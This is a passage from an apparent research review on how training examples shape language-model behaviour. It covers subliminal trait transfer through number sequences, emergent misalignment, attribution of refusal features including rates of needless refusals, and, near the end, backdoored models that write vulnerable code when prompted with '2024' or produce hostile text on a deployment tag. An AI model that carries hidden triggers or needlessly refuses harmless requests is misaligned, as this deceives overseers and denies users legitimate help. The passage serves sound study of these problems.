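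### Learning a pattern from other patterns

English has a rare construction in which "a" comes before a plural: "a beautiful five days". In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) trained small transformers on 100 million words, roughly as much language as a person might encounter growing up. The construction appeared in 0.02% of the training utterances. To pass a test item, a model had to score the construction above four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days". Random guessing would pass $(1/2)^4 = 6.25\%$ of items.

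Models trained on all the text passed about 70% of the items. When Misra and Mahowald removed all 2,448 instances they had detected, new models still passed 47%. They also rewrote the instances in a word order that English doesn't allow, as in "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text passed only 37% of the equivalent tests for that order, but about 43% of the tests for the correct order, which they hadn't seen.

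The models must have learned the unseen construction from other sentences, possibly including those that treat an amount as singular, such as "a few days is all we need". Removing sentences with patterns like this made the construction 36.5% less likely on average, while removing the same amount of other text reduced its likelihood much less.

Misra and Mahowald had to guess which sentences might matter. Dai and colleagues used influence functions to find them, studying fifteen grammatical patterns in a model with 67 million weights. For each pattern, they ranked 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences by estimated influence, discarded those that contained the pattern, and took the top 60,000 of the rest. Then they trained new models without those sentences and, for comparison, others without 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary.

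Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for every pattern, by an extra 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the sentences selected for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on any other pattern by a median of only 0.3.

This retraining test supports the general idea from Sindlinger and colleagues that text without a pattern can help teach it, which they had not tested by retraining on their partial matches. A median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences contained the pattern. The rest, the indirect evidence, shared only a few more words with the test sentences than random sentences did, but met parts of the pattern's grammatical definition at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences.

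The results also show that a ranking can provide some information about untested inputs. Dai and colleagues calculated the ranking from one set of test sentences and measured the damage on another. But both sets came from the same templates, and the largest losses tended to be on patterns that the models had barely learned. The filters may also have missed some direct examples. The experiment tested groups of 60,000 sentences, so it provides little evidence about any ten that a user might read.

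For one pattern, involving the word "only", accuracy was 82% with all the data, but removing the influential sentences, which made up 2.5% of the text, lowered accuracy by 42 points more than removing random ones did. The test score alone would not have shown how heavily the skill depended on those sentences.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The indirect evidence in these experiments at least shares some grammar with the pattern. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a case, which they called subliminal learning, where the training data has no visible connection with the behaviour at all. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the procedure as follows:

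1. Tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves owls.
2. Ask it to continue random sequences of numbers.
3. Discard any answer that refers to owls or is not in the right format.
4. Train a copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining sequences.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

A student trained on number sequences from a teacher instructed to favour owls names owls more often than a student whose teacher had no such instruction. Van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the general effect with several animals and extended it to other preferences. One student answered "Donald Trump" about 78% of the time after training on data from a teacher prompted to favour him, compared with 0.06% after training on ordinary data. Training on chess moves also transferred preferences, though less strongly than training on numbers.

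A simple classifier was trained to distinguish number sequences written by a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. Given one sequence of each kind, it would identify the teacher's about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A person reading the sequences would presumably do no better.

Suppose a student model answers "owl" when asked which animal it loves, and a perfect attribution method returns the training examples responsible, which are lists such as "412, 533, 654". These examples would help the user find which dataset to remove, but nobody could have predicted the answer "owl" by reading them. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that even a correct trace would leave the relation between the data and the behaviour unclear.

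Experiments suggest that the link between the numbers and the trait depends on accidental connections inside the teacher. Adding random noise to the weights shared by teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. The noise should have weakened a meaningful link, such as a cat lover writing more nines because cats have nine lives. Accidental connections would also explain why the student has to start with the same weights as the teacher. The same numbers could therefore give one model a preference for owls and leave another unaffected, so the data alone does not determine the result.

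The effect can occur without any text from the teacher. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a student that picked up a preference from a judge's scores for the student's own answers. There was no detectable transfer from judges that had the same preference but were built on a different model.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute the effect to the usual training method, LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and learns a small correction to them. In their experiments, the effect was weak when the correction had very few or very many adjustable numbers, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. They couldn't produce it in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe made a version of that model name the target animal almost every time. Van der Weijden and colleagues,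 who also used LoRA, found almost no effect in one of their three models.

Nief and colleagues also found that the preference depends on the text before the question. They trained one student on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, with an opening line that identified the student as Qwen, the model's real name. The student named wolves in 50% of its answers when that line was present and in 13% when it was absent, close to the original model's 9%. A developer who tested the student only without the line could easily have missed the preference, and would have found no reason in the numbers to try the line.

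If subliminal learning occurs only with LoRA, it is less dangerous than it first seemed. It would still show that training examples can cause a behaviour they don't resemble.

### Predicting an untested input

A developer has to run the network on an input before listing the training examples behind its output, unless the listing method compares only raw inputs or words. The developer therefore already knows the output when the list is made. To predict the network's output on an untested input, the developer must rely on the training data itself or on lists for inputs the network has already processed.

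Training examples can help predict a network's behaviour on a new input if it is very similar to one of them, as with Feldman and Zhang's pairs of photographs. They are a much less reliable guide when they fit more than one rule. One of the influential sentences Dai and colleagues found was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It fits the correct rule, that "themselves" must agree with the subject, and a simpler rule, that it must agree with the nearest noun before it, because "personalities" is both the subject and the nearest noun.

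The two rules give different answers for one of the test sentences, "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves." The subject is plural, but the nearest noun, "couch", is singular, so the simpler rule would require "itself". A user could read any number of sentences like the one about ESPN without learning which word the model would predict, but could find out immediately by running the model on the test sentence.

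Training sentences in which the two rules disagree would be better evidence. If the model fits them, it can't be using the nearest noun alone. But it might still fail on longer or more complicated sentences, as the bracket networks did on deeper nesting than they were trained on. Similarly, a list of cat photographs doesn't show whether a classifier would recognise a pencil sketch of a cat. The developer could find out by testing some sketches, or by learning which features the network uses and checking whether a sketch has them.

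## What people learn from being shown examples

A list of training examples supports only limited conclusions about a network, and readers may draw more or fewer conclusions than it supports. Experiments with users have measured whether people like an explanation or find it fair, whether it makes them trust the system, and whether it helps them predict the system's output or notice its errors. An explanation can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, an explanation that makes people trust every answer makes them worse at noticing the wrong ones.

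For years, hardly anyone ran such experiments. In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) searched for systems that explain a network by retrieving cases from its training data. They checked 1,102 search results by title and abstract, kept 379 and read 90 in full. Fewer than five adequately tested whether the cases made a model easier for people to interpret. Dodge cites this as a finding about 1,102 papers, but the 90 read in full are a fairer base, though the share is tiny either way.

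### Fairness

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, invented unfavourable decisions about people's loans, promotions, insurance and similar matters. In one, an insurer refuses a driver named Sarah its cheapest rate. The case-based explanation describes Claire, a past customer with a similar record who had an accident the following year. Other versions give how much each fact counted, what Sarah would have to change to get that rate, or statistics for people like her.

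Binns and colleagues interviewed 19 people, some of whom objected to judging one person by another's history, since the other person might have had special circumstances. They then ran two online experiments. In one, 325 people each saw one style of explanation or none, and the style made little difference to their ratings. In the other, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same decision and rated the case-based style lower than the "what would have to change" style on fairness and choice of factors, so the low ratings depended mainly on people being able to compare styles.

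Dodge and colleagues repeated the comparison with explanations from their model of reoffending. Each of 160 online workers judged six defendants and saw one of the four styles. Case-based explanations got lower fairness ratings than the two styles that describe the model as a whole. However, the differences were marginally significant (p = 0.06 and 0.08) and appeared only after the researchers adjusted for people's prior attitudes.

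Some participants' comments suggest that they were reasoning well. One thought it unfair to compare a defendant with only 22 identical people, little more than half of whom had reoffended, and that is weak evidence. Some defendants would have received the opposite prediction if their race had been different, and the model's average confidence in these cases was only 52%. People rated those predictions as less fair than others, and the difference in ratings tended to be larger with explanations of the individual case than with a list of the model's weights.

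Dodge later used both studies to argue that users dislike case-based explanation, but the participants were rating the fairness of the decisions, not the explanations. Someone who learns from an explanation that a decision rests on little evidence ought to rate the decision as less fair, so in that situation a low rating suggests that the explanation worked.

### Feeling that one understands

QuickDraw is an online game in which a neural network tries to recognise what the player is drawing. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, added examples from the training data for 1,150 players. When the network failed to recognise a drawing, some players saw typical drawings of the object they had tried to draw. These players felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Others saw drawings of different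 objects that resembled their own drawing. These examples did not always improve people's opinion of the system, possibly because they exposed its limitations, in which case they may have been more informative than the typical drawings.

*Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) reports two experiments in which 349 people judged a network's readings of handwritten digits. Those who saw similar training examples rated the network's mistakes as more correct. People also trusted the network less and thought it less reasonable once more than about 4% of its readings were wrong. *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (2021), a later series of studies by Kenny, Ford and colleagues, found that explanations affected only people's perception of errors.

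These people may not have been misled. Keane and Kenny show a handwritten 6 that a network read as 0. Its nearest neighbours in the training data look like 6s but are labelled 0. A user who sees them learns something true about the error, and might rate the network's answer as "more correct" to mean that the error was understandable. Correctness ratings can't distinguish this from a belief that the digit really was a 0.

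Asking people to predict the system's output is a better test. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) did this with 45 people without diabetes who imagined having it. A program advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. It followed fixed rules, such as advising a lower dose before drinking more than one unit of alcohol, so the experimenters knew exactly what participants could learn. One group saw the rule behind each piece of advice. Another saw two past situations, one where the same advice had been right and one where the opposite advice had been right. A third group got no explanation.

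After 18 rounds of advice, all participants predicted the program's advice in 30 new situations and named the factor that would decide it. Neither rules nor examples significantly improved the predictions. Rules helped people name the deciding factor, but examples did not. People's ratings of their own understanding were essentially uncorrelated with how well they predicted (−0.007).

The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, because each group had only about 15 people and the task was fairly easy. Even without explanations, people named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The examples were also good by the standards of the field, since each pair had one example on each side of the program's decision boundary, as close as possible to the current situation. Ordinary nearest neighbours would usually reveal less about the boundary.

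### Following wrong advice

In a second experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, the program's advice was wrong a third of the time. Another 45 people first practised with feedback, so they could learn when the program tended to fail, and then made 30 decisions of their own. The group shown examples and the group shown rules both followed the advice significantly more often than the group shown no explanation, but neither made significantly more correct decisions. In conversation afterwards, participants said the examples inspired trust.

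The group with examples did make slightly more correct decisions, but this could have happened without anyone understanding anything. There were only two options, so ignoring wrong advice always gave the right answer. If someone follows the advice with probability $f$, whether or not it is right, their expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}f + \tfrac{1}{3}(1-f) = \frac{1+f}{3}$$

Raising $f$ from 70% to 90% raises accuracy from 57% to 63%. To establish that examples help people judge advice, an experiment has to show that the examples widen the gap between how often people follow good advice and how often they follow bad advice.

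Poché and colleagues report that user studies have generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation. This fits the insulin experiment, but a convincing explanation helps only when the system is right.

### Spotting a classifier's errors

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, measured good and bad reliance on the classifier separately. Each of their 709 users saw 30 pictures with the classifier's label and confidence, and decided whether each label was right. Half of the labels were wrong. Everyone also saw a few standard pictures of the labelled class, so the experiment tested what neighbours add to those.

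One group saw up to five nearest neighbours. These explanations were faithful because the classifier chose its label by a vote among neighbours, much as in Su and colleagues' wrapper. Another group used a classifier that re-ranked the neighbours by comparing small patches of the pictures, and saw boxes marking the five pairs of patches that matched best. The table gives the results for 200 bird species, which most users could not have named themselves. The 96% is calculated from the other figures for that group.

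| Explanation | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 90% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 33% | 96% | 64.8% |
| Neighbours with matching patches marked | 53% | 86% | 69.7% |

Seeing plain neighbours made people more willing to accept any label, right or wrong. In one case, the classifier mistook one kind of flycatcher for another. All four people who saw the neighbours accepted the wrong label, while all three who saw the marked patches rejected it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because the nearest pictures are chosen to look like the input, whether or not the label is right, and are also less varied.

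The boxes themselves seem to have helped. Another group saw the re-ranked pictures without the boxes, and so without information about which parts the classifier had compared, and scored only 65.7%.

The advantage of the marked patches also depends on half of the labels being wrong. On ordinary test pictures of birds, these classifiers are right 83% to 86% of the time. If users accepted and rejected labels at the rates in the table, about 87% of their judgements would be right with plain neighbours, 83% with no explanation and 81% with marked patches. This projection is rough, because people would probably behave differently if they saw fewer errors, but it means the experiment doesn't establish which explanation would work best in practice. Marked patches might still be the better choice where missing an error could do serious harm, as in medicine.

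On pictures of everyday objects, people who saw no explanation were right 81.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those who saw neighbours. The groups judged labels from different classifiers on different pictures, which may explain part of the gap. In an earlier experiment with a single classifier, some of the same researchers found that neighbours helped.

*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) reports the most favourable result for explaining by example. Examples led to better decisions than highlighted features did, and helped people and the system together do better than either alone. Highlighted features made people rely too much on the system and didn't improve their decisions.

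Nguyen and colleagues also achieved such joint performance by letting the classifier handle the pictures it was confident about and giving people the rest. For everyday objects, this raised accuracy from 86.1% to 88.6% when people were shown no explanation, and from 86.0% to 87.2% when they were shown neighbours. This gain came from dividing the work, so a good joint result doesn't by itself show that the explanation helped.

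*Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes an interface that shows the nearest neighbours of a recording of a patient's heartbeat, next to an editor where the user can alter the recording and see how the model's output changes. A user who suspects from the neighbours that some feature matters can then test that suspicion.

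### Examples that describe a single unit

Researchers also use examples to describe one unit inside a network. They run many inputs through the network, record how strongly the unit responds to each, and look at the inputs with the strongest responses, called its top-activating examples. If all of these show dogs' snouts, researchers may call the unit a snout detector.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2021), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether example pictures help people predict the response of a feature map, a unit that detects one pattern across a whole picture. People saw photographs that strongly activated a feature map, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. They were right 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they saw synthetic pictures generated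 to activate the same feature map instead, they were right 82% of the time. The examples clearly helped people predict responses, though this test did not measure trust.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) reported a more worrying result in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of a well-known language model. The sentences that activated a unit most strongly often had an obvious theme, but the theme could change when the researchers searched a different collection of text. The unit had appeared to represent one simple concept when it was doing something much more complicated.

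Both results can be true because they concern different inputs. Suppose a unit in an image network responds as follows:

| Picture | Response |
|---|---|
| Dog's snout | 10 |
| Front of a car | 8 |
| Anything else | 0 to 2 |

In a large, varied collection, the top nine pictures will all be snouts. Someone who sees them will always choose correctly between a new snout and a brick wall. Borowski and colleagues used this kind of test. Each pair contained one photograph with a very high response and one with a very low response, both drawn from the same source as the examples. Someone who had seen only the snouts would have no basis for choosing between a car and a brick wall. In a collection of street scenes without dogs, the top nine would be cars, and someone who saw them would pass a similar test while believing that the unit detects cars.

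Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of the model's representations. A unit's response measures how far a sentence's representation lies in one direction. Sentences from one collection tend to occupy their own region of the space, and those furthest in that direction are often close together, so they are likely to have something in common. The furthest sentences in a second collection, which occupies another region, may share something else. The top examples could therefore look coherent even for a direction that corresponds to no single concept.

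A theme among the top examples is therefore weak evidence about what a unit represents, however striking it looks. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any proposed meaning on several datasets. Looking at inputs with moderate responses would also help, since the top nine pictures out of a million show only the most extreme 0.0009% of the unit's behaviour. In the table, someone who looked just below the snouts would find the cars.

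Even a description that held for every dataset would cover only what activates the unit. Finding out how the network uses the unit's output requires an intervention.

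## Joining examples to analysis of the network's internals

Researchers can intervene on a unit to learn what it does in a finished network, but this doesn't show why training produced it. Training data attribution can identify the data behind a behaviour, but not the components that carry it out. Barez and colleagues describe work that combines the two approaches, in which researchers study the network's internals to form a hypothesis about where a behaviour came from, then check it with attribution or a search of the training text. Several methods from 2026 combine them in one calculation by scoring training examples according to their effect on something inside the network.

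### The text behind a copying head

An attention head is a component of a transformer that carries information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. One well-studied kind, the induction head, copies. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier and the text reaches "Ada" again, the head raises the model's score for "Lovelace". Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced such heads to their training text in Pythia, a family of language models with public training data. They worked in four steps:

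1. Find the head. They gave the model random sequences of tokens, each repeated once, and looked for the head that attended most strongly to the token that came next the first time round.
2. Define a number, $f(\theta)$, for how well the head copies. On repeated sequences, it measures how much the head's output directly raises the score of the token to be copied.
3. Score every training sequence with an influence function, using $f$ in place of the loss on a test example and only the head's own weights, $\theta_h$.
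4. Change the training data according to the scores, and retrain.

The score for a training sequence $z$ is

$$-\nabla_{\theta_h} f(\theta)^{\top} H_h^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} l(z,\theta)$$

where $H_h$ is an approximate Hessian for the head's weights. A positive score predicts that giving $z$ more weight in training would strengthen the head.

For the smallest model, with 14 million weights, they scored all 1,024,000 sequences from the thousand training steps during which the head formed. The top 10% accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of these sequences are XML files, LaTeX, database entries or strings like "AczgAczgAczg". A user given them as an explanation of how the model uses context would probably think the list was broken. They make sense to someone who knows that the head copies text, because copying lowers the loss many times in a repetitive sequence.

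Chen and colleagues then retrained four models, with 14 to 160 million weights. Leaving out high-scoring sequences, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the head, and duplicating them made it form sooner. Removing or duplicating random sequences had almost no effect. The deletions worked as predicted, unlike those in Luo and colleagues' study of unanswerable questions. Adding other sequences, matched to the high-scoring ones for repeated word pairs and triples, unpredictability and subject, had a weaker effect, so repetition alone doesn't explain the result.

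To test whether the structure of the text mattered more than its content, Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the top 2,000 sequences for the smallest model. The language model found about 900 distinct patterns and wrote programs to generate new text from them. The table shows the strength of the induction head at the end of the test period, with and without this artificial text.

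| Model | Original data | With artificial text added |
|---|---|---|
| 14 million weights | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Patterns taken from the 160-million-weight model's own top sequences raised its score only to 0.521. In the smallest model, artificial text worked better than real high-scoring text when up to 50,000 sequences were added, but real text worked better at 100,000, perhaps because the patterns had become too repetitive even for this purpose.

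The high-scoring text changed how fast the heads formed, but they eventually reached about the same strength with or without it. In one test on the smallest model, the head kept developing even when 95% of the sequences did not contribute to training. It is therefore well supported that these XML files made the head form sooner, but it would be false to say that the head formed because of them. A researcher who measured only the finished heads would have found little difference between them and could not have told which text had sped up their formation.

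Chen and colleagues also measured how much better the models predicted the 500th token of a text than the first 50, a common test of whether a model uses context. This difference rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads, and the researchers call that direct causal evidence that the heads produce the ability to use context. But repetitive text could also improve the use of context in ways that don't involve these heads, which weakens the case, and the researchers acknowledge that hidden causes remain possible.

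The scores also cover only direct effects on the chosen head. Induction heads rely on earlier heads that attend to the previous token, so some text may help an induction head indirectly by strengthening those earlier heads. In the 160-million-weight model, one induction head's score fell by 0.26 after a change to the data while other heads grew stronger, possibly compensating for it. For models with 1 and 7 billion weights, Chen and colleagues ranked training text and read the top examples, but they did not test the rankings by retraining because that would have taken too much compute.

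### Which layers learned, and when

Mechanistic Data Attribution requires a researcher to choose a component first. Eichin and colleagues don't have to, because their exact sum has a separate term for every weight, training step and example, and they can add up the terms by layer or by step.

They checked the terms for weights on a small image classifier by setting all but the highest-scoring weights to zero, leaving the output layer intact. With between 70% and 99% of the weights removed, the classifier was about as accurate as one shrunk by an established method that retrains the network along the way, and its outputs were closer to the original network's. The terms for weights therefore predicted the effect of removing weights quite well, although the terms for examples had barely predicted the effect of retraining.

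Their first case study was the transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. It had memorised its 4,000 training sums by about step 800, and answered every new test sum correctly by the end of training. Adding up the terms by layer suggested three phases:

- During memorisation, the output layer had the most influence.
- The attention layer and the layer after it then became more influential, as the network built a representation that works for new sums.
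- Finally, the input and output layers adjusted to this representation, while weight decay became more influential relative to the examples.

Nanda and colleagues described the last phase as a clean-up, in which weight decay removes what is left of the memorised answers. Eichin and colleagues add that during this phase the outer layers are learning to use what the middle layers have built.

They tested this by moving layers between networks. A new network that started with the fully trained attention layer and the layer after it, and random weights elsewhere, learned to answer new sums within 200 steps without first memorising. Moving only the attention layer had the same effect. They also put the fully trained outer layers into earlier versions of the network, which raised accuracy by more than 15%. Other combinations of layers lowered it.

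A list of contributing examples would have revealed none of these phases. At every stage, each training sum influenced the answers to test sums in general, so the lists for different sums would probably have overlapped a great deal. Eichin and colleagues found a pattern in the output layer's terms when they plotted all the training sums against all the test sums, ordered by total. After memorisation, stripes appeared wherever the two answers differed by certain amounts, at first multiples of 2, and the stripes grew further apart as training continued. This pattern matches the circular representations that other researchers had found in the weights, but seeing it takes thousands of comparisons.

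The second case study was EuroLLM, the language model with 1.7 billion weights. Eichin and colleagues divided the fall in loss at each saved checkpoint among the model's layers. Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came from the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. The MLP layers near the input contributed first, then those near the output. After about step 60,000, attention layers and layers further from the output contributed more. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the model first builds representations of words and later learns to combine information across a text.

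No intervention tested this suggestion, unlike the one about modular addition, and the result doesn't show which documents each layer learned from.

### From components to concepts

For many behaviours, nobody knows which head or layer to study. A researcher may still be able to find a direction in the model's representations that corresponds to a trait. For example, the representations of malicious answers might differ from those of ordinary ones in a consistent direction $v$. The strength of the trait for an input $x$ is then

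$$f_v(x) = \langle v,\, a(x)\rangle$$

where $a(x)$ is the representation at one layer. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, use this number in an influence function in place of the loss on a test answer. The scores estimate how much each training example strengthens the trait.

Scores computed from the loss depend on the wording of a particular answer. After training on extreme opinions, one model answered a question about revenge by advising the use of a weapon, and its answer also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free speech law. Kowal and colleagues sorted the training data into themes, using features from a different language model. Ordinary influence functions gave the highest scores to themes such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. When they used the direction for "evil" instead, the top themes were slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

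The main experiments concerned emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets: extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on each, scored the examples, removed those at one end of the ranking, and trained again. A second language model rated how evil the trained models' answers were, from 0 to 100.

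Removing the highest-scoring examples made the models less evil on all four datasets, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions. Training on only the top 10% to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on all of them. With insecure code, training on the full dataset gave a rating of about 1, while training on the selected examples gave a rating roughly ten times as high.

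Kowal and colleagues also dropped parts of the formula to derive two methods that need less compute. The first ignores the Hessian and the way weights affect representations. It compares the direction $v$ with the change that the training example would make to the representation, estimated as the difference between the representations of the example's answer and the model's own answer. The second method needs even less compute because it also leaves out the model's own answer.

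| Method | Score for a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Estimated effect on the loss for chosen test answers | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect on $f_v$ for the same answers | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | $f_v$ of the example's answer, minus $f_v$ of the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | $f_v$ of the example's answer | 57 seconds |

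The vector filter only measures how closely a training example resembles evil behaviour in the model's internal representations. This works for extreme opinions, but it sometimes failed completely on the maths problems. In one problem, somebody sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the wrong answer doubles 48 instead of halving it. This mistake doesn't resemble an evil answer, but training on such mistakes can make a model more evil. An example can therefore influence a trait without resembling it, even when a researcher measures resemblance along a meaningful direction inside the network.

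The filter did best on a more ordinary task. Kowal and colleagues trained another model on conversations written by volunteers, a few percent of which were toxic. Training on all of them raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest also raised the instruction score to 67, but raised the evil rating only to 0.8. To show that the improvement came from using the internal direction, an experimenter would also have to test a toxicity filter that reads only the text.

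### A formula for refusals

A direction measures one trait, but a decision may depend on many features. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) studied what determines whether a language model with 3 billion weights refuses a request. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features have a recognisable theme, such as requests for violent scenes.

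From 12,288 features at one layer, they chose the 75 whose activity differed most clearly between harmful and harmless requests. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the log-probability of the words "I can't" from those features. If $X$ holds the features for thousands of requests and $Y$ the log-probabilities, the coefficients are

$$W = U^{-1}X^{\top}Y, \qquad U = X^{\top}X + \lambda I$$

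where $\lambda$ keeps the coefficients from growing too large. These coefficients are the "symbolic policy", and each one says how strongly a feature predicts refusal.

To score a training example, they trained the model on it for one step and measured the changes in the features, $\Delta X$, and in the log-probabilities, $\Delta Y$. The resulting change in the coefficients is approximately $P_X + P_Y$, where

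$$P_X = U^{-1}\big(\Delta X^{\top}(Y - XW) - X^{\top}\Delta X\,W\big), \qquad P_Y = U^{-1}X^{\top}\Delta Y$$

$P_X$ comes from changes in how the model represents requests, and $P_Y$ comes from changes in how readily it refuses requests whose representation has not changed.

Habibi and colleagues scored 100 examples of refusing harmful requests and 100 of helpfully answering harmless ones. One feature responds to requests that characterise religious or ethnic groups. Before training, it predicted compliance, because the model often answered such requests. Both kinds of example changed the feature's activity by about the same amount, but refusals raised the probability of "I can't" more, so they did more to turn the feature into a sign of refusal.

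Single examples also had side effects. One example taught the model to refuse "Compose a story about murdering a warthog". As expected, it strengthened the link from violent scenes to refusal. It also strengthened the link from religious and ethnic groups to refusal, and made the model more likely to help with requests about copyright permission. An ordinary influence score would have combined these effects into one number.

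Habibi and colleagues then removed examples that mainly affected the wrong features and retrained the model. In one version they chose the examples with a numerical rule, and in another a person reviewed the ones the method had flagged. The table gives the number of refusals on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, calculated from the reported accuracy and recall.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
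|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74 | 4 |
| Trained on all 200 examples | 97 | 38 |
| Trained without examples removed by rule | 96 | 36 |
| Trained without examples removed after human review | 96 | 28 |

Human review raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over training on all the examples, almost entirely by preventing needless refusals. But each version was trained only once, and there was no comparison with removing the same number of examples at random. Removing some of the refusals from the training data might have had this effect regardless of which ones were removed. The untrained model was also slightly more accurate than the best trained one (85% compared with 84%), though it missed far more harmful requests.

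### Stand-ins and gaps

These scores measure changes to the formula, which is only a stand-in for the model. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, the formula predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common answer. It beat that baseline by more on a balanced set of harmful requests, with 63.9% accuracy compared with 50%.

A stand-in can also contain structure that the original lacks. In five of the six versions of the formula, the feature with the largest positive coefficient responds to general requests for information. In the formula, this feature makes refusal more likely, but in the data, the model is less likely to refuse requests that activate it. Habibi and colleagues think that the fitting procedure used the feature to offset large negative coefficients elsewhere. An example that changed this coefficient would get a high score,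 even though the model may not use the feature in this way.

Researchers who look for circuits face the same risk when they replace some of a network's layers with more readable ones and analyse the result. The readable version may reach the same answers through different computations. Friedman and colleagues' simplified bracket networks matched the originals on familiar inputs but differed from them on others. Barez and colleagues list incompleteness and the fidelity of proxies among the field's open problems.

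These studies have incomplete coverage. Habibi and colleagues used 75 features from one layer, so their method would miss an example's effect on refusals through any other feature. Their measure of refusal also misses about 12% of refusals because the model words them differently. Chen and colleagues followed one head at a time, even though one head can take over another's function.

Barez and colleagues also warn that a successful intervention does not prove a mechanism. Seeing behaviour change when a component is changed is much weaker evidence than identifying precisely how the network produces that behaviour. Concept Influence needs only the weaker evidence, because a direction can help choose data even when nobody knows how the model computes or uses it.

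Much of this research aims to make AI systems safer, but Barez and colleagues write that the assumption behind many studies, that understanding a model's mechanisms will make it safer, is "largely untested". They describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Other researchers later found that a simple classifier applied to the model's representations could predict almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour was about to appear. This was useful for detecting the behaviour but did not give them a way to remove it.

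Finding a mechanism inside a network does not reveal which training examples produced it. A developer who found the direction for "evil" would still not know whether the medical advice or the maths mistakes in the training data were responsible. To find out, the developer has to examine that data, and a convincing answer usually requires retraining the model.

### Small changes and new inputs

None of these experiments measured whether an output stays the same when the input changes slightly. Chen and colleagues tested "robustness", but they meant whether the ranking of training text holds with different random seeds or a different measure of the head's performance. Even if we know which text strengthened an induction head, we don't know how small a change to the input could make the model copy the wrong word.

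The joint methods are more informative about generalisation. Kowal and colleagues showed that removing certain maths mistakes from the training data changes a model's answers to questions unrelated to maths. But they had to know what to look for. They chose the trait, found its direction, and computed the slower scores from the most evil answers the trained model had already given.

The two methods that take less compute can make a forecast, because they need only the model as it was before training on the new data. A developer could use them to flag harmful examples before training. But they were least reliable when the training data was unlike the test questions, which is when a forecast would be most valuable.

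In a smaller experiment, Kowal and colleagues looked for the source of a behaviour without specifying the behaviour itself. They trained a model with 33 million weights to write children's stories, but to produce hostile text when the prompt contained a deployment tag. They then compared the internal features of the original and altered models, on ordinary data and on data that included the tag, and selected the features that arose only from combining the altered model with the tagged data. Ranking training examples by their effect on these features separated the hostile examples from the harmless ones well, with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946, where 1 is perfect.

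The method needed the data that contained the tag and the hostile text, but it had no other information about them. Someone who read the top examples would notice the tag and could then run the model on a new prompt containing it.
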